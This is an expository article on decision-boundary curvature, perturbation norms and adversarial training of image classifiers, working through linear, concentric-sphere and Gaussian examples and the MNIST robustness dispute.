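# Decision boundary curvature and adversarial robustness in classifiers trained against L2 and L-infinity perturbations

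## Perturbation norms, adversarial training and what it means for a boundary to be flat

An image classifier takes the pixel values of a picture, scores each of a fixed list of classes, such as "dog" or "ship", and answers with the class that scores highest. Most modern classifiers are neural networks. For almost any picture that an ordinarily trained network classifies correctly, an attacker can compute a change that makes the answer wrong but is too slight for a person to notice. Researchers call the altered picture an adversarial example, and a classifier is robust to the extent that its answers stay correct despite such changes. The standard remedy is adversarial training, in which the network learns from pictures altered to mislead it.

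Adversarial training requires a measure of how small a change to an image is, usually the L2 or L-infinity norm. The L2 norm is the ordinary length of the change, the square root of the sum of the squared pixel changes. The L-infinity norm is the largest change to any single pixel value. The decision boundary is the set of inputs at which the two highest class scores are equal, and a picture must cross it before the network's answer changes. *Curvature Dynamic Black-box Attack* (Sun, 2025) reported that adversarial training produces flatter decision boundaries near images "regardless of the perturbation distribution", under L2 and L-infinity alike, even though networks trained under the two norms learn from different altered pictures. If training under every norm flattens the boundary, robustness might be one geometric property and the choice of norm a detail. Whether it is depends on what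 "flat" means and on what else about the boundary affects how easily a picture crosses it.

### Two kinds of ball

Much of the research uses CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes. Each one has 32 by 32 pixels with three colour values per pixel, so a picture is a list $x$ of 3,072 numbers, usually scaled to lie between 0 and 1. A perturbation $\delta$ is a second list of the same length, added to the first. Its two sizes are

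$$\|\delta\|_2=\sqrt{\textstyle\sum_i \delta_i^2}\,,\qquad \|\delta\|_\infty=\max_i|\delta_i|.$$

The perturbation budget, written ε, is the largest size the attacker may use. Perturbations within budget form a ball around the image, and this ball is round for L2 and a cube for L-infinity. Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2020) introduced *RobustBench*, a public leaderboard of robust classifiers with budgets of 0.5 in L2 and 8/255 in L-infinity for CIFAR-10. (Image files store each colour value as a whole number from 0 to 255.) For ImageNet, a collection of larger photographs, the L-infinity budget is 4/255. They took these budgets from earlier work, where the aim was a ball small enough that the true label should stay the same everywhere inside it.

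The two CIFAR-10 balls differ greatly in size, and neither contains the other. At a corner of the L-infinity cube, all 3,072 values have moved by the full 8/255, so the change has an L2 length of $\tfrac{8}{255}\sqrt{3072}\approx 1.74$, about three and a half times the L2 limit of 0.5. Corners are the extreme case, but a point drawn at random from the cube still has an L2 length of about 1.0. The L2 ball also extends outside the cube in places. An attacker restricted to an L2 length of 0.5 can change a single colour value by the full 0.5, which is about sixteen times the L-infinity limit. If the change is spread evenly over the picture, the same L2 length moves each value by only about 2.3/255.

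*VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) calls the L2 budget the weaker threat. On CIFAR-10, the leaderboard's 20 L2 models average 76.4% accuracy under attack in their own norm, compared with 53.4% for its 98 L-infinity models. This comparison is rough because the two groups contain different networks. Still, comparing an L2 model with an L-infinity model at the usual budgets means varying the size of the perturbation as well as the norm.

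### Training against the worst case

Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, put adversarial training in the form that most later work uses. Let $L(\theta,x,y)$ be the loss, a number that is large when a network with parameters $\theta$ does badly on picture $x$ with true label $y$, and let $S$ be the ball of allowed perturbations. Training then seeks

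$$\min_\theta\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\delta\in S} L(\theta,x+\delta,y)\Big].$$

The inner maximisation is an attack on the current network, and the outer minimisation is ordinary training on the attacked images. The training norm affects this formula only through the shape of $S$.

Nobody can solve the inner problem exactly for a large network, so Mądry and colleagues approximate it with projected gradient descent. The attack starts at a random point in the ball, takes a step that raises the loss, moves back to the ball if the step has left it, and repeats. Under L-infinity, the usual step changes every pixel value by the same amount, up or down according to the sign of the gradient. Under L2, the step follows the gradient itself, so the values with the most influence on the loss move most. For CIFAR-10, Mądry and colleagues took seven steps of 2/255 inside an L-infinity ball of radius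 8/255. *From Approximation to Emergence* (Zhao, 2026) gives the first-order result behind both rules: the strongest perturbation within a small budget ε raises the loss by about ε times the dual norm of the gradient, which is the L2 norm for L2 attacks and the L1 norm (the sum of absolute entries) for L-infinity attacks.

Researchers usually score the finished network by its robust accuracy, the share of test pictures that it classifies correctly under every perturbation in the ball. Computing this share exactly is NP-hard even for networks with a single layer, as Croce and colleagues point out, so researchers report the share that survives the strongest attack they tried. The reported figure is an upper bound, because an attack that nobody ran might succeed on more pictures. Stronger attacks lowered the bound considerably for the CIFAR-10 network of Mądry and colleagues, which correctly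 classified 87.3% of unaltered test pictures, 56.1% after a one-step attack, 50.0% after seven steps and 45.8% after twenty. To guard against weak attacks, RobustBench runs four different ones in sequence, each on the pictures that survived the previous attacks. In July 2026 the best L-infinity model in Bunzel's catalogue had a robust accuracy of 75.28% on that test.

*Optimism in the Face of Adversity* (Ortiz-Jiménez, Modas and colleagues, 2020) defines a related measure, the average boundary distance, which doesn't depend on a budget. The boundary distance of a picture is the size of the smallest perturbation that moves it across the decision boundary. A picture counts towards true robust accuracy at budget ε when the network classifies it correctly and its boundary distance, in the same norm, is greater than ε. Neither definition includes curvature, so if flatness matters for robustness,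 it must matter through boundary distance.

### The curvature of a boundary

For an image of class $i$, let $j$ be the class on the other side of the nearest part of the decision boundary, and let $F(x)=f_i(x)-f_j(x)$ be the difference between the two class scores. $F$ is positive where class $i$ scores higher and negative where class $j$ does, and the boundary between them is the set where $F=0$. Paiton, Schultheiss and colleagues (2026) use this definition in *The geometry of neural network decision boundaries*, which has the advantage that $F$ can be differentiated.

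The gradient $\nabla F$ is perpendicular to the boundary. Scaled to length one it becomes the boundary normal, $n=\nabla F/\|\nabla F\|_2$, which tells us which way the boundary faces. Boundary curvature is the rate at which the normal turns as a point moves along the boundary. The Hessian $H_F$, the table of second derivatives of $F$, records how the gradient changes as $x$ moves in any direction, and it needs two adjustments. Only movement along the boundary counts, so one projects the Hessian onto the tangent space, the set of directions perpendicular to $n$. And a given change in the gradient turns a long gradient through a smaller angle than a short one, so one divides by the gradient's length:

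$$K=\frac{P\,H_F\,P}{\|\nabla F\|_2},\qquad P=I-nn^{\top}.$$

The eigenvalues of $K$ along the tangent directions are the principal curvatures. A boundary in CIFAR-10's input space has 3,071 of them at each point, one fewer than the number of input dimensions, and it is flat at that point if all of them are zero. "Flatter" is vaguer, since it can refer to the largest principal curvature or to the average. On a saddle-shaped surface, the average can be zero while the surface bends strongly in opposite directions.

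We can check the formula on a sphere of radius $R$, which is the zero set of $F(x)=\|x\|_2^2-R^2$. The gradient is $2x$, with length $2R$ on the sphere, and the Hessian is twice the identity matrix. Projecting the Hessian onto the tangent space leaves an eigenvalue of 2 in every tangent direction, and dividing by $2R$ gives $1/R$, the known curvature of the sphere. $K$ also has an eigenvalue of zero in the normal direction, but this comes from the projection and is not a curvature of the sphere.

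That extra zero explains a dispute in the literature. Paiton and colleagues tested a version of this formula, which Poole and colleagues had used in 2016, on spheres of several sizes and judged it incorrect. For radius 0.1, where every principal curvature should be 10, they found an average error of 5.0 in two dimensions, 2.0 in five and 1.0 in ten. Those errors equal 10 divided by the number of dimensions, as they would if one value were a false zero and the rest were correct. The same pattern holds at every radius they tried. The formula is exact on the tangent space, and it agrees with the general expression that Paiton and colleagues derive in their appendix.

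The sign of a curvature depends on which class comes first in $F$. Paiton and colleagues choose it so that curvature is positive where the boundary bends around the image, as a sphere bends around its centre. At the boundary point nearest to the image in L2, positive curvature cannot exceed one divided by the distance, because a boundary that curved more tightly would be closer to the image at some other point. For an image at distance 0.5, the maximum is 2. Negative curvature, where the boundary bulges towards the image, has no such limit.

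### Loss curvature

Much work on "curvature" and robustness concerns the curvature of the loss, not of the decision boundary. Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues (2018), in *Robustness via curvature regularization, and vice versa*, computed the eigenvalues of the Hessian of the loss with respect to the input, at the image itself. Loss curvature measures how fast the gradient of the loss changes as the image changes. It is much easier to compute than boundary curvature because training software already computes gradients of the loss and there is no need to find the boundary first.

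A linear classifier has a flat decision boundary, but its loss can still be curved. Let $F(x)=w\cdot x+b$, with the logistic loss $\log(1+e^{-F})$ for an image of the first class. If $p$ is the probability that the classifier gives to the correct class, the loss Hessian is $p(1-p)\,ww^{\top}$. Its largest eigenvalue is $p(1-p)\|w\|_2^2$, which equals $\|w\|_2^2/4$ on the boundary. Doubling all the scores quadruples the loss curvature there without moving the boundary. Conversely, if the boundary is a sphere of small radius $R$ and the scores are all very close to zero, the loss is nearly flat everywhere, but the boundary still has curvature $1/R$.

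With two classes, the curvature of the loss and the curvature of the boundary are exactly linked. The boundary is the set of inputs where the loss equals $\log 2$, so replacing $F$ with the loss in the formula above gives the boundary curvature, up to sign. That requires evaluating the Hessian on the boundary, projecting it and dividing by the gradient's length. Taking the largest eigenvalue of the raw loss Hessian omits all three steps, and in the flat example that eigenvalue consists entirely of bending along the normal, which the projection would have removed. Sun draws the distinction explicitly and objects that most earlier measurements were of losses or scores. *Low-Cost Hard-Label Adversarial Attack with Theoretical Foundations* (2026) still conflates the two, using the top eigenvalue of the loss Hessian to estimate how sharply the boundary bends.

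### Networks made of flat pieces

The formula has another problem with networks that use the ReLU, the most common building block in image classifiers. This function returns zero for negative inputs and leaves positive inputs unchanged. A network built from ReLUs and linear operations is piecewise linear. Its input space divides into a vast number of regions, and inside each region every class score, and so $F$, is a linear function plus a constant, which makes the Hessian of $F$ zero there. The boundary consists of flat facets and bends only at the creases between them, where the second derivatives do not exist. Together the facets can approximate a curved surface, as a thousand-sided polygon approximates a circle. But the formula, applied literally, gives zero at almost every boundary point of a ReLU network, whether or not the network is robust.

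One way round this is to measure over a distance. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues replace the Hessian $H$ of the loss $\ell$, acting on a direction $z$, with a finite difference,

$$Hz\approx\frac{\nabla\ell(x+hz)-\nabla\ell(x)}{h},$$

and keep the step $h$ large enough to span many regions. The result describes how the gradient varies at the scale $h$, which suits the subject, since an adversarial perturbation also has a definite size. It makes the curvature depend on the choice of $h$, though, and measurements taken with different steps are not directly comparable. Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues defend the general approach on the ground that ReLU networks look smooth at scales somewhat coarser than their linear regions.

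Paiton and colleagues instead replaced the ReLU with the ELU, which follows an exponential curve for negative inputs where the ReLU is flat. They report that this had little effect on accuracy with or without an attack. They computed curvature from actual second derivatives, which require no step size. But they measured it in ELU networks, so applying their results to ReLU networks requires assuming that both kinds learn boundaries of much the same shape.

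### Curvature, distance and direction

Early work on adversarial training suggested that robust boundaries would be complicated rather than flat. Mądry and colleagues illustrated their paper with a scatter of points that a straight line separates, and drew an L-infinity ball, which is a square in two dimensions, around each point. The line cut through several squares, and any boundary that avoided them all had to weave between them. They argued that robust classification needs a "significantly more complicated" boundary, and they found that small networks trained against a strong attack assigned every picture to the same class. However, that result is about how large a network has to be, and the drawing only illustrates an idea. Sun's claim is only about local stretches of boundary, and a boundary can curve a great deal over the whole input space and still be nearly flat along any short stretch.

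Even locally, a boundary's curvature is a separate property from its distance. Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues remark that, for classifiers in general, how easily an attacker can get a picture misclassified depends on how far away the boundary is and not on its shape. Compare a picture at L2 distance 0.5 from a flat boundary with one at the centre of a spherical boundary of radius 0.5. The smallest successful perturbation has the same length in both cases, though the curvatures are 0 and 2. If the flat boundary were at distance 0.05 instead, a perturbation a tenth as long would reach it. Curvature changes how many perturbations of a given length succeed. Any step of length 0.5 from the centre reaches the sphere, whereas a step of that length in a random direction in 3,072 dimensions typically moves only about 1/55 of its length perpendicular to the flat boundary at distance 0.5, which is too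 little to reach it.

The remaining property is the direction of the normal. The smallest L2 perturbation points along it, so the normal gives the mix of pixel changes to which the classifier is most sensitive near that picture. It may put nearly all its weight on a few pixel values or spread it over thousands. Curvature does not measure this, because the formula for $K$ uses ordinary L2 lengths and angles whatever norm the network trained under, and rotating a boundary leaves its principal curvatures unchanged. Rotation does change the L-infinity distance to the boundary, even if the L2 distance stays fixed.

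## A perfectly flat boundary measured in two norms

A linear classifier's boundary has no curvature, so it shows the effect of the boundary's direction alone. With $F(x)=w\cdot x+b$ and one weight in $w$ for each pixel value, the boundary is a hyperplane, the many-dimensional equivalent of a flat plane, and its normal $n=w/\|w\|_2$ is the same at every point.

### The distance formula

Suppose a picture $x$ has a positive score $F(x)$. A perturbation $\delta$ changes the score by exactly $w\cdot\delta$, so it reaches the boundary when $w\cdot\delta=-F(x)$. The dual norm of $w$ is the largest change that a perturbation of size one can make:

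$$\|w\|_*=\max_{\|\delta\|\le 1} w\cdot\delta .$$

A perturbation of size $r$ can therefore lower the score by at most $r\|w\|_*$, and at least one perturbation of that size does so. The distance to the boundary is the smallest $r$ that brings the score down to zero:

$$d(x)=\frac{|F(x)|}{\|w\|_*}.$$

The dual norms for L-infinity and L2 attacks are L1 and L2, respectively, as in the first-order result for the loss, but for a linear score the result is exact for perturbations of any size. Moving every pixel value by $r$ against the sign of its weight lowers the score by $r\sum_i|w_i|$. An attacker limited in L1 lowers the score most by putting the whole perturbation on the pixel value with the largest absolute weight, so the dual norm of L1 is L-infinity.

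The closed form for projecting a point onto a plane in any norm is older than the study of adversarial examples. Mangasarian (1997) used it in *Arbitrary-Norm Separating Plane* to place a plane between two sets of points. Zhao points out that in the L-infinity case, an image classifier's small weights add up. A classifier that relies on thousands of weak cues can therefore lose its whole score to a perturbation that barely changes any one of them.

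### Two hyperplanes in 3,072 dimensions

Dividing the L2 distance by the L-infinity distance leaves only the normal:

$$\frac{d_2}{d_\infty}=\frac{\|w\|_1}{\|w\|_2}=\|n\|_1 .$$

Since $n$ has an L2 norm of 1, its L1 norm in $d$ dimensions is between 1 and $\sqrt{d}$. It is 1 when only one entry is nonzero and $\sqrt{d}$ when all entries have the same absolute value. For CIFAR-10's 3,072 pixel values, $\sqrt{d}$ is about 55.4.

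Two hyperplanes lie at L2 distance 1 from the same image. The first has a normal along a single pixel value, and the second has a normal with equal weight on every pixel value.

| Normal | L1 distance | L2 distance | L-infinity distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| One pixel value | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| All 3,072 equally | 55.4 | 1 | 0.018 (4.6/255) |

Both boundaries are perfectly flat, and an L2 attack needs the same size of perturbation to cross either one. An L-infinity attack needs a perturbation 55 times smaller to cross the second than the first. At the usual CIFAR-10 budgets, both hyperplanes are safe from an L2 attack of size 0.5, but an L-infinity attack of size 8/255 easily crosses the second. To be safe from that attack, the second hyperplane would have to be at an L2 distance of 1.74 from the input. Under L1, the first hyperplane is the more vulnerable one.

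(The formula ignores the requirement that pixel values stay between 0 and 1. With that limit, an attacker can reach the first hyperplane only if the relevant pixel value starts at one end of its range, so the contrast is if anything larger than the table shows.)

Flatness alone therefore cannot make a classifier robust in both norms. Even flatness and L2 distance together do not determine L-infinity robustness, since the two hyperplanes also have the same L2 distance. Two networks can both have flat boundaries near their test images, as Sun reported for adversarially trained networks, and still differ widely in L-infinity robustness.

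### What flatness does settle

In any norm, an input's distance to a flat boundary depends only on its score and the classifier's weights. In *Adversarial Robustness Curves*, Göpfert, Göpfert and Hammer (2019) apply this to a whole set of inputs with a robustness curve, which shows the share that an attacker can get misclassified at each budget ε. With a linear classifier, changing the norm multiplies every input's distance by the same constant, so it only stretches or compresses the curve along the budget axis. If one input is farther from the boundary than another in L2, it is also farther in L-infinity.

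On a curved boundary, unlike a flat one, the factor that converts L2 distance to L-infinity distance varies from point to point, because the boundary's normal changes direction. Göpfert and colleagues showed the effect with points placed at L2 distance 1 from the parabola $x_2=x_1^2$. As the perturbation budget grows, the fraction of points that can be pushed across the boundary jumps from zero to one at a single L2 budget, but rises in steps under L-infinity. The conversion factors can differ by a ratio of at most $\sqrt2$ in two dimensions, but by a ratio of about 55 in 3,072 dimensions.

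A network whose boundary is flat only near each picture falls between these cases. The conversion works for a single picture, but two pictures may lie near flat stretches that face different ways, and then each needs its own factor. The flat stretch must also be wide enough to include the points where the smallest L2 and L-infinity perturbations meet the boundary. The L-infinity perturbation usually meets it at a different point, farther from the picture in L2.

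### From two norms to a third

Flatness also allows an inference between norms that curved boundaries do not. Croce and Hein (2019), in *Provable robustness against all adversarial l_p-perturbations for p ≥ 1*, asked what robustness in both L1 and L-infinity implies for the norms in between, such as L2. Suppose that the boundary cuts neither the L1 ball of radius $\epsilon_1$ around a picture nor the L-infinity ball of radius $\epsilon_\infty$. If the boundary is flat, both balls lie on the same side of it. Any line segment from a point in one ball to a point in the other then lies on that side as well. Together these segments fill the convex hull of the two balls, which extends well beyond the balls themselves, and the classifier is robust in any L2 ball that fits inside the hull. The largest such ball has radius

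$$\epsilon_2=\frac{\epsilon_1}{\sqrt{\epsilon_1/\epsilon_\infty-\alpha+\alpha^2}},$$

where $\alpha$ is the fractional part of $\epsilon_1/\epsilon_\infty$.

The same result follows from the distance formula. Robustness in L1 means no weight is larger than $F/\epsilon_1$ in absolute value, and robustness in L-infinity means the absolute weights add up to at most $F/\epsilon_\infty$. The L2 distance is shortest when $\|w\|_2$ is as large as these limits allow, which happens when as many weights as possible are at the maximum. The sum limit allows $k$ such weights, where $k$ is the whole part of $\epsilon_1/\epsilon_\infty$, plus one more weight at $\alpha$ times the maximum. Then $\|w\|_2^2=(F/\epsilon_1)^2(k+\alpha^2)$, and dividing $F$ by $\|w\|_2$ gives the formula.

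*Adversarial Robustness against Multiple and Single l_p-Threat Models via Quick Fine-Tuning* (Croce and Hein, 2022) applies this to CIFAR-10 with an L1 budget of 12 and an L-infinity budget of 8/255. The ratio of the budgets is 382.5, so $\alpha=0.5$ and the radius is $12/\sqrt{382.25}\approx 0.614$. The paper gives 0.6178, which does not match its formula, but the difference is harmless because both values are above the usual L2 budget of 0.5. The least favourable flat boundary has equal weight on 382 of the 3,072 pixel values and half that weight on one other.

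The guarantee is much weaker if the boundary is curved. Consider a perturbation that changes one pixel value by just over 8/255 and each of the others by about 1/255. It lies just outside both the L1 and L-infinity balls, and its L2 length is only 0.218. A curved boundary could pass through that point without touching either ball, but a flat one could not. The usual L2 budget of 0.5 lies between 0.218 and the 0.614 guaranteed for a flat boundary, so robustness in L1 and L-infinity is enough if the boundary is flat but may not be if it is curved. This inference works only for norms between the two. A flat boundary just outside the L2 budget may still be only 2.3/255 away in L-infinity.

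The result is no longer exact for ReLU networks, which are linear only within each of their regions. The argument holds as long as the convex hull stays inside the region containing the image. Beyond that region, the boundary may bend towards the image and cut into the hull without touching either ball. In their 2019 guarantee for ReLU networks, Croce and Hein therefore replaced each boundary distance with the distance to the region's edge wherever the edge is closer. They also added a term to the training loss that pushes both the edges and the boundary away from the training images.

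The 2022 paper makes no such guarantee and calls the linear result "at least a rule of thumb" for standard ReLU networks. As evidence, Croce and Hein report similar L2 robustness curves for networks fine-tuned with different pairs of L1 and L-infinity budgets, chosen to give about the same predicted L2 radius.

### Which way trained boundaries face

The linear case gives a reason to expect L2 and L-infinity training to produce different normals, although the two hyperplanes are extreme cases and the normals might be much the same in practice. An L-infinity attacker can lower the correct class's score by $\epsilon\|w\|_1$, so training against that attacker is ordinary training with the score reduced by this amount. The reduction acts as a penalty that pulls every nonzero weight towards zero with equal force, however small the weight is. Under L2 the reduction is $\epsilon\|w\|_2$, and the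 pull on a weight $w_i$ is proportional to $w_i/\|w\|_2$. This pull fades as the weight shrinks, so weak weights tend to become small without reaching zero.

Chalasani, Chen and colleagues (2018) showed in *Concise Explanations of Neural Networks using Adversarial Training* that, for one-layer networks, a step of L-infinity training shrinks, on average, the weights of features whose association with the label is weaker than ε, assuming those features are independent of the others once the label is known. Gong, Dou and Farnia (2024) reached a similar conclusion for deep networks in *Structured Gradient-based Interpretations via Norm-Regularized Adversarial Training*, using a first-order approximation. When ε is small, L-infinity training acts roughly like a penalty on the L1 norm of the input gradient, which is the gradient of the class score with respect to the pixel values. This penalty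 favours sparse gradients, in which a few entries account for most of the total magnitude.

The first measurements compared L-infinity training with ordinary training. Chalasani and colleagues used the Gini index, which is 0 when all entries have the same size and approaches 1 when a single entry dominates. L-infinity training raised the index by 0.06 on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, and by 0.081 on CIFAR-10. An L1 penalty on the network's weights, without adversarial training, raised it by only 0.004 and 0.022. They applied the index to the output of Integrated Gradients rather than to the gradient itself. This method averages gradients along a path from a baseline picture and multiplies each entry by that pixel's change from the baseline. A pixel that matches the baseline therefore counts as zero whatever its gradient, so the result depends on the picture as well as the network.

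*Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps* (Bhusal, Alam and Rastogi, 2026) reports the index for raw input gradients. L-infinity training raised it from 0.49 to 0.68 on CIFAR-10 and from 0.54 to 0.74 on Fashion-MNIST, a set of small clothing images, but only from 0.51 to 0.53 on ImageNette, a ten-class subset of ImageNet. The smaller rise may be due to the training budget, which was 1/255 for ImageNette and about 25 times as large, 0.1, for the other two datasets. There were no L2-trained networks for comparison, so the increases could be an effect of adversarial training in general.

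Lunk, Garreau and colleagues (2026), in *Explaining the Saliency Map Sparsity of Adversarially-Trained Neural Networks*, made the comparison between norms. They used Hoyer sparsity, which for a gradient $g$ in $d$ dimensions is

$$\frac{\sqrt d-\|g\|_1/\|g\|_2}{\sqrt d-1}.$$

The ratio $\|g\|_1/\|g\|_2$ also converts between L2 and L-infinity distance at a flat boundary. On this scale, the hyperplane that depends on one pixel value scores 1 and the one that weights all of them equally scores 0. The measure also ignores the gradient's length. This matters because adversarial training changes the length, and a shorter gradient has more entries close to zero even if its direction stays the same.

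Lunk and colleagues trained ResNet-18 models on CIFAR-10 at several perturbation budgets in each norm. L-infinity training made the gradients sparser, and larger budgets increased the effect. L2 training had little effect on sparsity, which fell as the budget grew. L-infinity training also increased gradient sparsity in a larger network, ResNet-50, on ImageNet. Very few gradient entries were exactly zero, but most were extremely small, so the gradients were only approximately sparse.

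The same paper includes a two-dimensional experiment where the boundary can be seen directly. Labels inside a central square were random, so every boundary through the square was equally accurate. Small networks trained against L-infinity attacks produced a boundary with long stretches parallel to the axes, where the normal points along a single axis. Networks trained against L2 attacks produced a roughly diagonal boundary, whose normal has components of about equal size. Both boundaries were far simpler than the wildly oscillating one that ordinary training produced.

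For real images the effect can be small. Lunk and colleagues also trained two-layer networks to distinguish frogs from ships in CIFAR-10, and the average Hoyer sparsity of the gradient rose from about 0.12 with ordinary training to 0.20 with L-infinity training. Even the higher value is no greater than expected for a random direction in 3,072 dimensions, about 0.21. The increase in sparsity corresponds to a drop in the ratio $\|g\|_1/\|g\|_2$ from about 48.9 to 44.5. If the boundary is flat and its normal is as sparse as the gradient at the image, the L-infinity distance to a boundary at L2 distance 1 rises from 5.2/255 to 5.7/255, or about 10%.

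## Two concentric spheres, where the best boundary depends on the norm

A flat boundary's direction determines how its distances in two norms compare, but the hyperplanes above had no data around them, so neither was the better classifier. Khoury and Hadfield-Menell (2018), in *On the Geometry of Adversarial Examples*, fixed the data and asked where the best boundary lies. One class lies on a sphere of radius $r_1$, and the other on a larger sphere of radius $r_2$ with the same centre. An attacker may start from any point on either sphere. There is no data between the spheres, so any closed boundary in the gap that encloses the inner sphere classifies all the unaltered data correctly. These boundaries differ only in robustness.

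### The decision axis

In a given norm, the decision axis is the set of points in the gap between the spheres that are equally far from the nearest data in each class. Khoury and Hadfield-Menell measure a boundary by its reach, the smallest distance from any data point to the boundary. No boundary has a larger reach in a given norm than that norm's decision axis.

In the L2 norm, the shortest path from a point in the gap to either sphere runs along the radius, so the L2 axis is the sphere of radius $(r_1+r_2)/2$, midway between the classes. With $r_1=1$ and $r_2=3$, its radius is 2 and every data point is at distance 1 from it.

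The L-infinity ball is a cube. Put one directly above the north pole of the inner sphere, the point $(0,\dots,0,r_1)$, with its bottom face resting on the pole. If its half-width is $\Delta$, its centre is at height $r_1+\Delta$ and its upper corners are at $(\pm\Delta,\dots,\pm\Delta,\,r_1+2\Delta)$. Let it grow until those corners touch the outer sphere. The centre is then at L-infinity distance $\Delta$ from both classes, which puts it on the L-infinity axis. In a space of $d$ dimensions, a corner has $d-1$ coordinates of size $\Delta$ and one of size $r_1+2\Delta$, so

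$$(d-1)\Delta^2+(r_1+2\Delta)^2=r_2^2,\qquad \Delta=\frac{r_2^2-r_1^2}{2r_1+\sqrt{4r_1^2+(d+3)(r_2^2-r_1^2)}}.$$

For radii 1 and 3 and the 3,072 dimensions of a CIFAR-10 picture, the square root is about 156.9 and $\Delta$ is about 0.050. The centre of the cube is straight above the pole, so its L2 distance from the pole is also 0.050. An L2 attacker who starts at the pole needs a perturbation of length 1 to cross the L2 boundary but only 0.05 to cross the L-infinity boundary. The cube has to be this small because its corners are $\sqrt d$ times as far from its centre as its faces are, so for fixed radii $\Delta$ shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt d$.

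### How far the two boundaries conflict

Khoury and Hadfield-Menell conclude that "no single decision boundary can be optimally robust in all norms", but the spheres do not quite support this under the score the paper uses. In L-infinity, the spheres are closest along a diagonal, where changing every coordinate by $2/\sqrt d\approx 0.036$ leads from one to the other, so no boundary can have an L-infinity reach above 0.018. The midway sphere, which is the L2 axis, has this maximum reach because a perturbation of L2 length 1 must change some coordinate by at least $1/\sqrt d$. The L2 axis therefore matches the L-infinity axis in worst-case L-infinity robustness and is far more robust in L2.

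The two norms do conflict under a stricter standard, which requires every data point to be at least half as far from the boundary as it is from the other class. In L2, only the midway sphere meets this standard, but in L-infinity that sphere fails it. For example, the inner pole is 0.051 from the nearest point on the outer sphere in L-infinity. The midway sphere divides that gap into 0.031 on the inner side and only 0.020 on the outer side, whereas the L-infinity axis leaves 0.025 on each side. Curvature makes the split uneven, as it did with the parabola of Göpfert and colleagues.

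The loss of L2 robustness is also more localized than the theorem may suggest. Khoury and Hadfield-Menell remark that most of the L-infinity axis approaches the inner sphere as the dimension grows, but their proof covers only the poles. If we balance the distances in the same way for a randomly chosen direction in many dimensions, the L-infinity axis lies at a radius of about 1.9, close to the midway sphere.

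*Provable tradeoffs in adversarially robust classification* (Dobriban, Hassani and colleagues, 2022) analyses a case where the conflict needs no such qualification. The two classes are round Gaussian clouds with means $\mu$ and $-\mu$. If the classes are equally common, the best of all classifiers against L2 attacks shorter than $\mu$ has a flat boundary whose normal points along $\mu$. The best linear classifier against L-infinity attacks of size ε also has a flat boundary, but its normal points along a modified $\mu$, with every entry moved towards zero by ε and entries smaller than ε in absolute value set to zero.

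Suppose $\mu$ has one entry of 1 and 3,071 entries of 0.03, and the clouds have a standard deviation of 1. An L-infinity attacker with a budget of 8/255, or 0.031, can cancel all the small entries, so the L-infinity normal points along the single large one. With that normal, robust accuracy is 83% against the L-infinity attack and 69% against an L2 attack of size 0.5. With the L2 normal, it is 67% against the L-infinity attack and 93% against the L2 attack. Both boundaries have zero curvature, but using the normal for the other norm lowers robust accuracy by 16 points against the L-infinity attack and 24 points against the L2 attack. This conflict depends on the data, and it disappears if $\mu$ has only one nonzero entry, because the two normals are then the same.

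### Why flattening the midway sphere would hurt

Every principal curvature of the midway sphere is 1/2. It is the only boundary at L2 distance 1 from all the data, so any change of shape, including flattening, brings it closer to one class or the other.

In two dimensions, a ReLU network's boundary is made of straight segments, so we can count how many it needs to stay at least an L2 distance ε from both circles. Each segment can cover an angle of at most $2\arccos\frac{r_1+\varepsilon}{r_2-\varepsilon}$ around the centre. With radii 1 and 3, three segments are enough to separate the circles. Keeping a distance of 0.5 takes four segments, 0.9 takes eight, and 0.99 takes 23. The more robust polygon has more corners but turns less at each one, by an average of 16 degrees with 23 corners compared with 120 degrees with three.

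Removing sharp bends from a boundary is therefore different from making it flat. Adversarial training could smooth a jagged boundary, which would lower the curvature found in measurements like Sun's, but the most robust boundary could still be curved. Below a certain curvature, flattening the boundary further would bring it closer to the data.

The number of flat pieces grows exponentially with dimension. By Khoury and Hadfield-Menell's bound, a ReLU network that keeps an L2 distance of 0.75 from both spheres in 3,072 dimensions needs more than $10^{460}$ linear regions. For this one problem, the bound supports the view of Mądry and colleagues that robust classification needs a more complicated boundary. (The bound counts regions, not parameters. A network can have exponentially many regions with a manageable number of units.)

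### The experiment on spheres

To test the theorem, Khoury and Hadfield-Menell trained networks on concentric spheres of increasing dimension, using Wong and Kolter's loss, which bounds the worst case within an L-infinity ball. They then attacked the networks in L2 and found that robustness fell as the dimension rose, which they take as confirmation.

Another experiment in the same paper makes this less conclusive. The classes were two parallel planes a distance of 2 apart, differing in a single coordinate. The flat boundary halfway between them is best in both L2 and L-infinity, so the norms do not conflict. Khoury and Hadfield-Menell trained networks on this problem against L2 attacks of size 1, and ever smaller L2 attacks succeeded as they added dimensions along which the data did not vary. L2 robustness can evidently fall with dimension for reasons unrelated to the training norm. Unlike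 the planes, the spheres have data spread over all their dimensions, but the falling curve for the spheres does not by itself show that the networks had learned the L-infinity axis.

### The dispute over MNIST

Khoury and Hadfield-Menell offered their theorem to explain a result on MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits. In *Towards the first adversarially robust neural network model on MNIST*, Schott, Rauber and colleagues (2018) had attacked the L-infinity-trained network of Mądry and colleagues in three ways, limiting the perturbation's L2 norm to 1.5, its L-infinity norm to 0.3, or the number of changed pixels to 12. They compared the network with an ordinary one and with two versions of their own model, ABS, which learns to generate pictures of each digit and chooses the digit that best accounts for the input. One version, binary ABS, first turns every pixel black or white.

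| Model | L2, 1.5 | L-infinity, 0.3 | 12 pixels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | 8% | 0% | 19% |
| L-infinity-trained network | 35% | 88% | 0% |
| ABS | 80% | 8% | 78% |
| Binary ABS | 39% | 77% | 82% |

Schott and colleagues wrote that the L-infinity-trained network "overfits on the $L_\infty$ metric". Khoury and Hadfield-Menell disagreed. They wrote that the network "performed exactly as intended" and pointed out that ABS and Binary ABS also did well in one norm and poorly in the other.

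They have the better case on the word "overfitting", which normally means good performance on training data that does not carry over to new data. This network's L-infinity robustness did carry over to test digits. Its training also gave little reason to expect robustness in L2. No perturbation's L-infinity norm exceeds its L2 norm, so resistance to every L-infinity change of up to 0.3 guarantees resistance to L2 changes only up to 0.3, a fifth of the budget that Schott and colleagues used.

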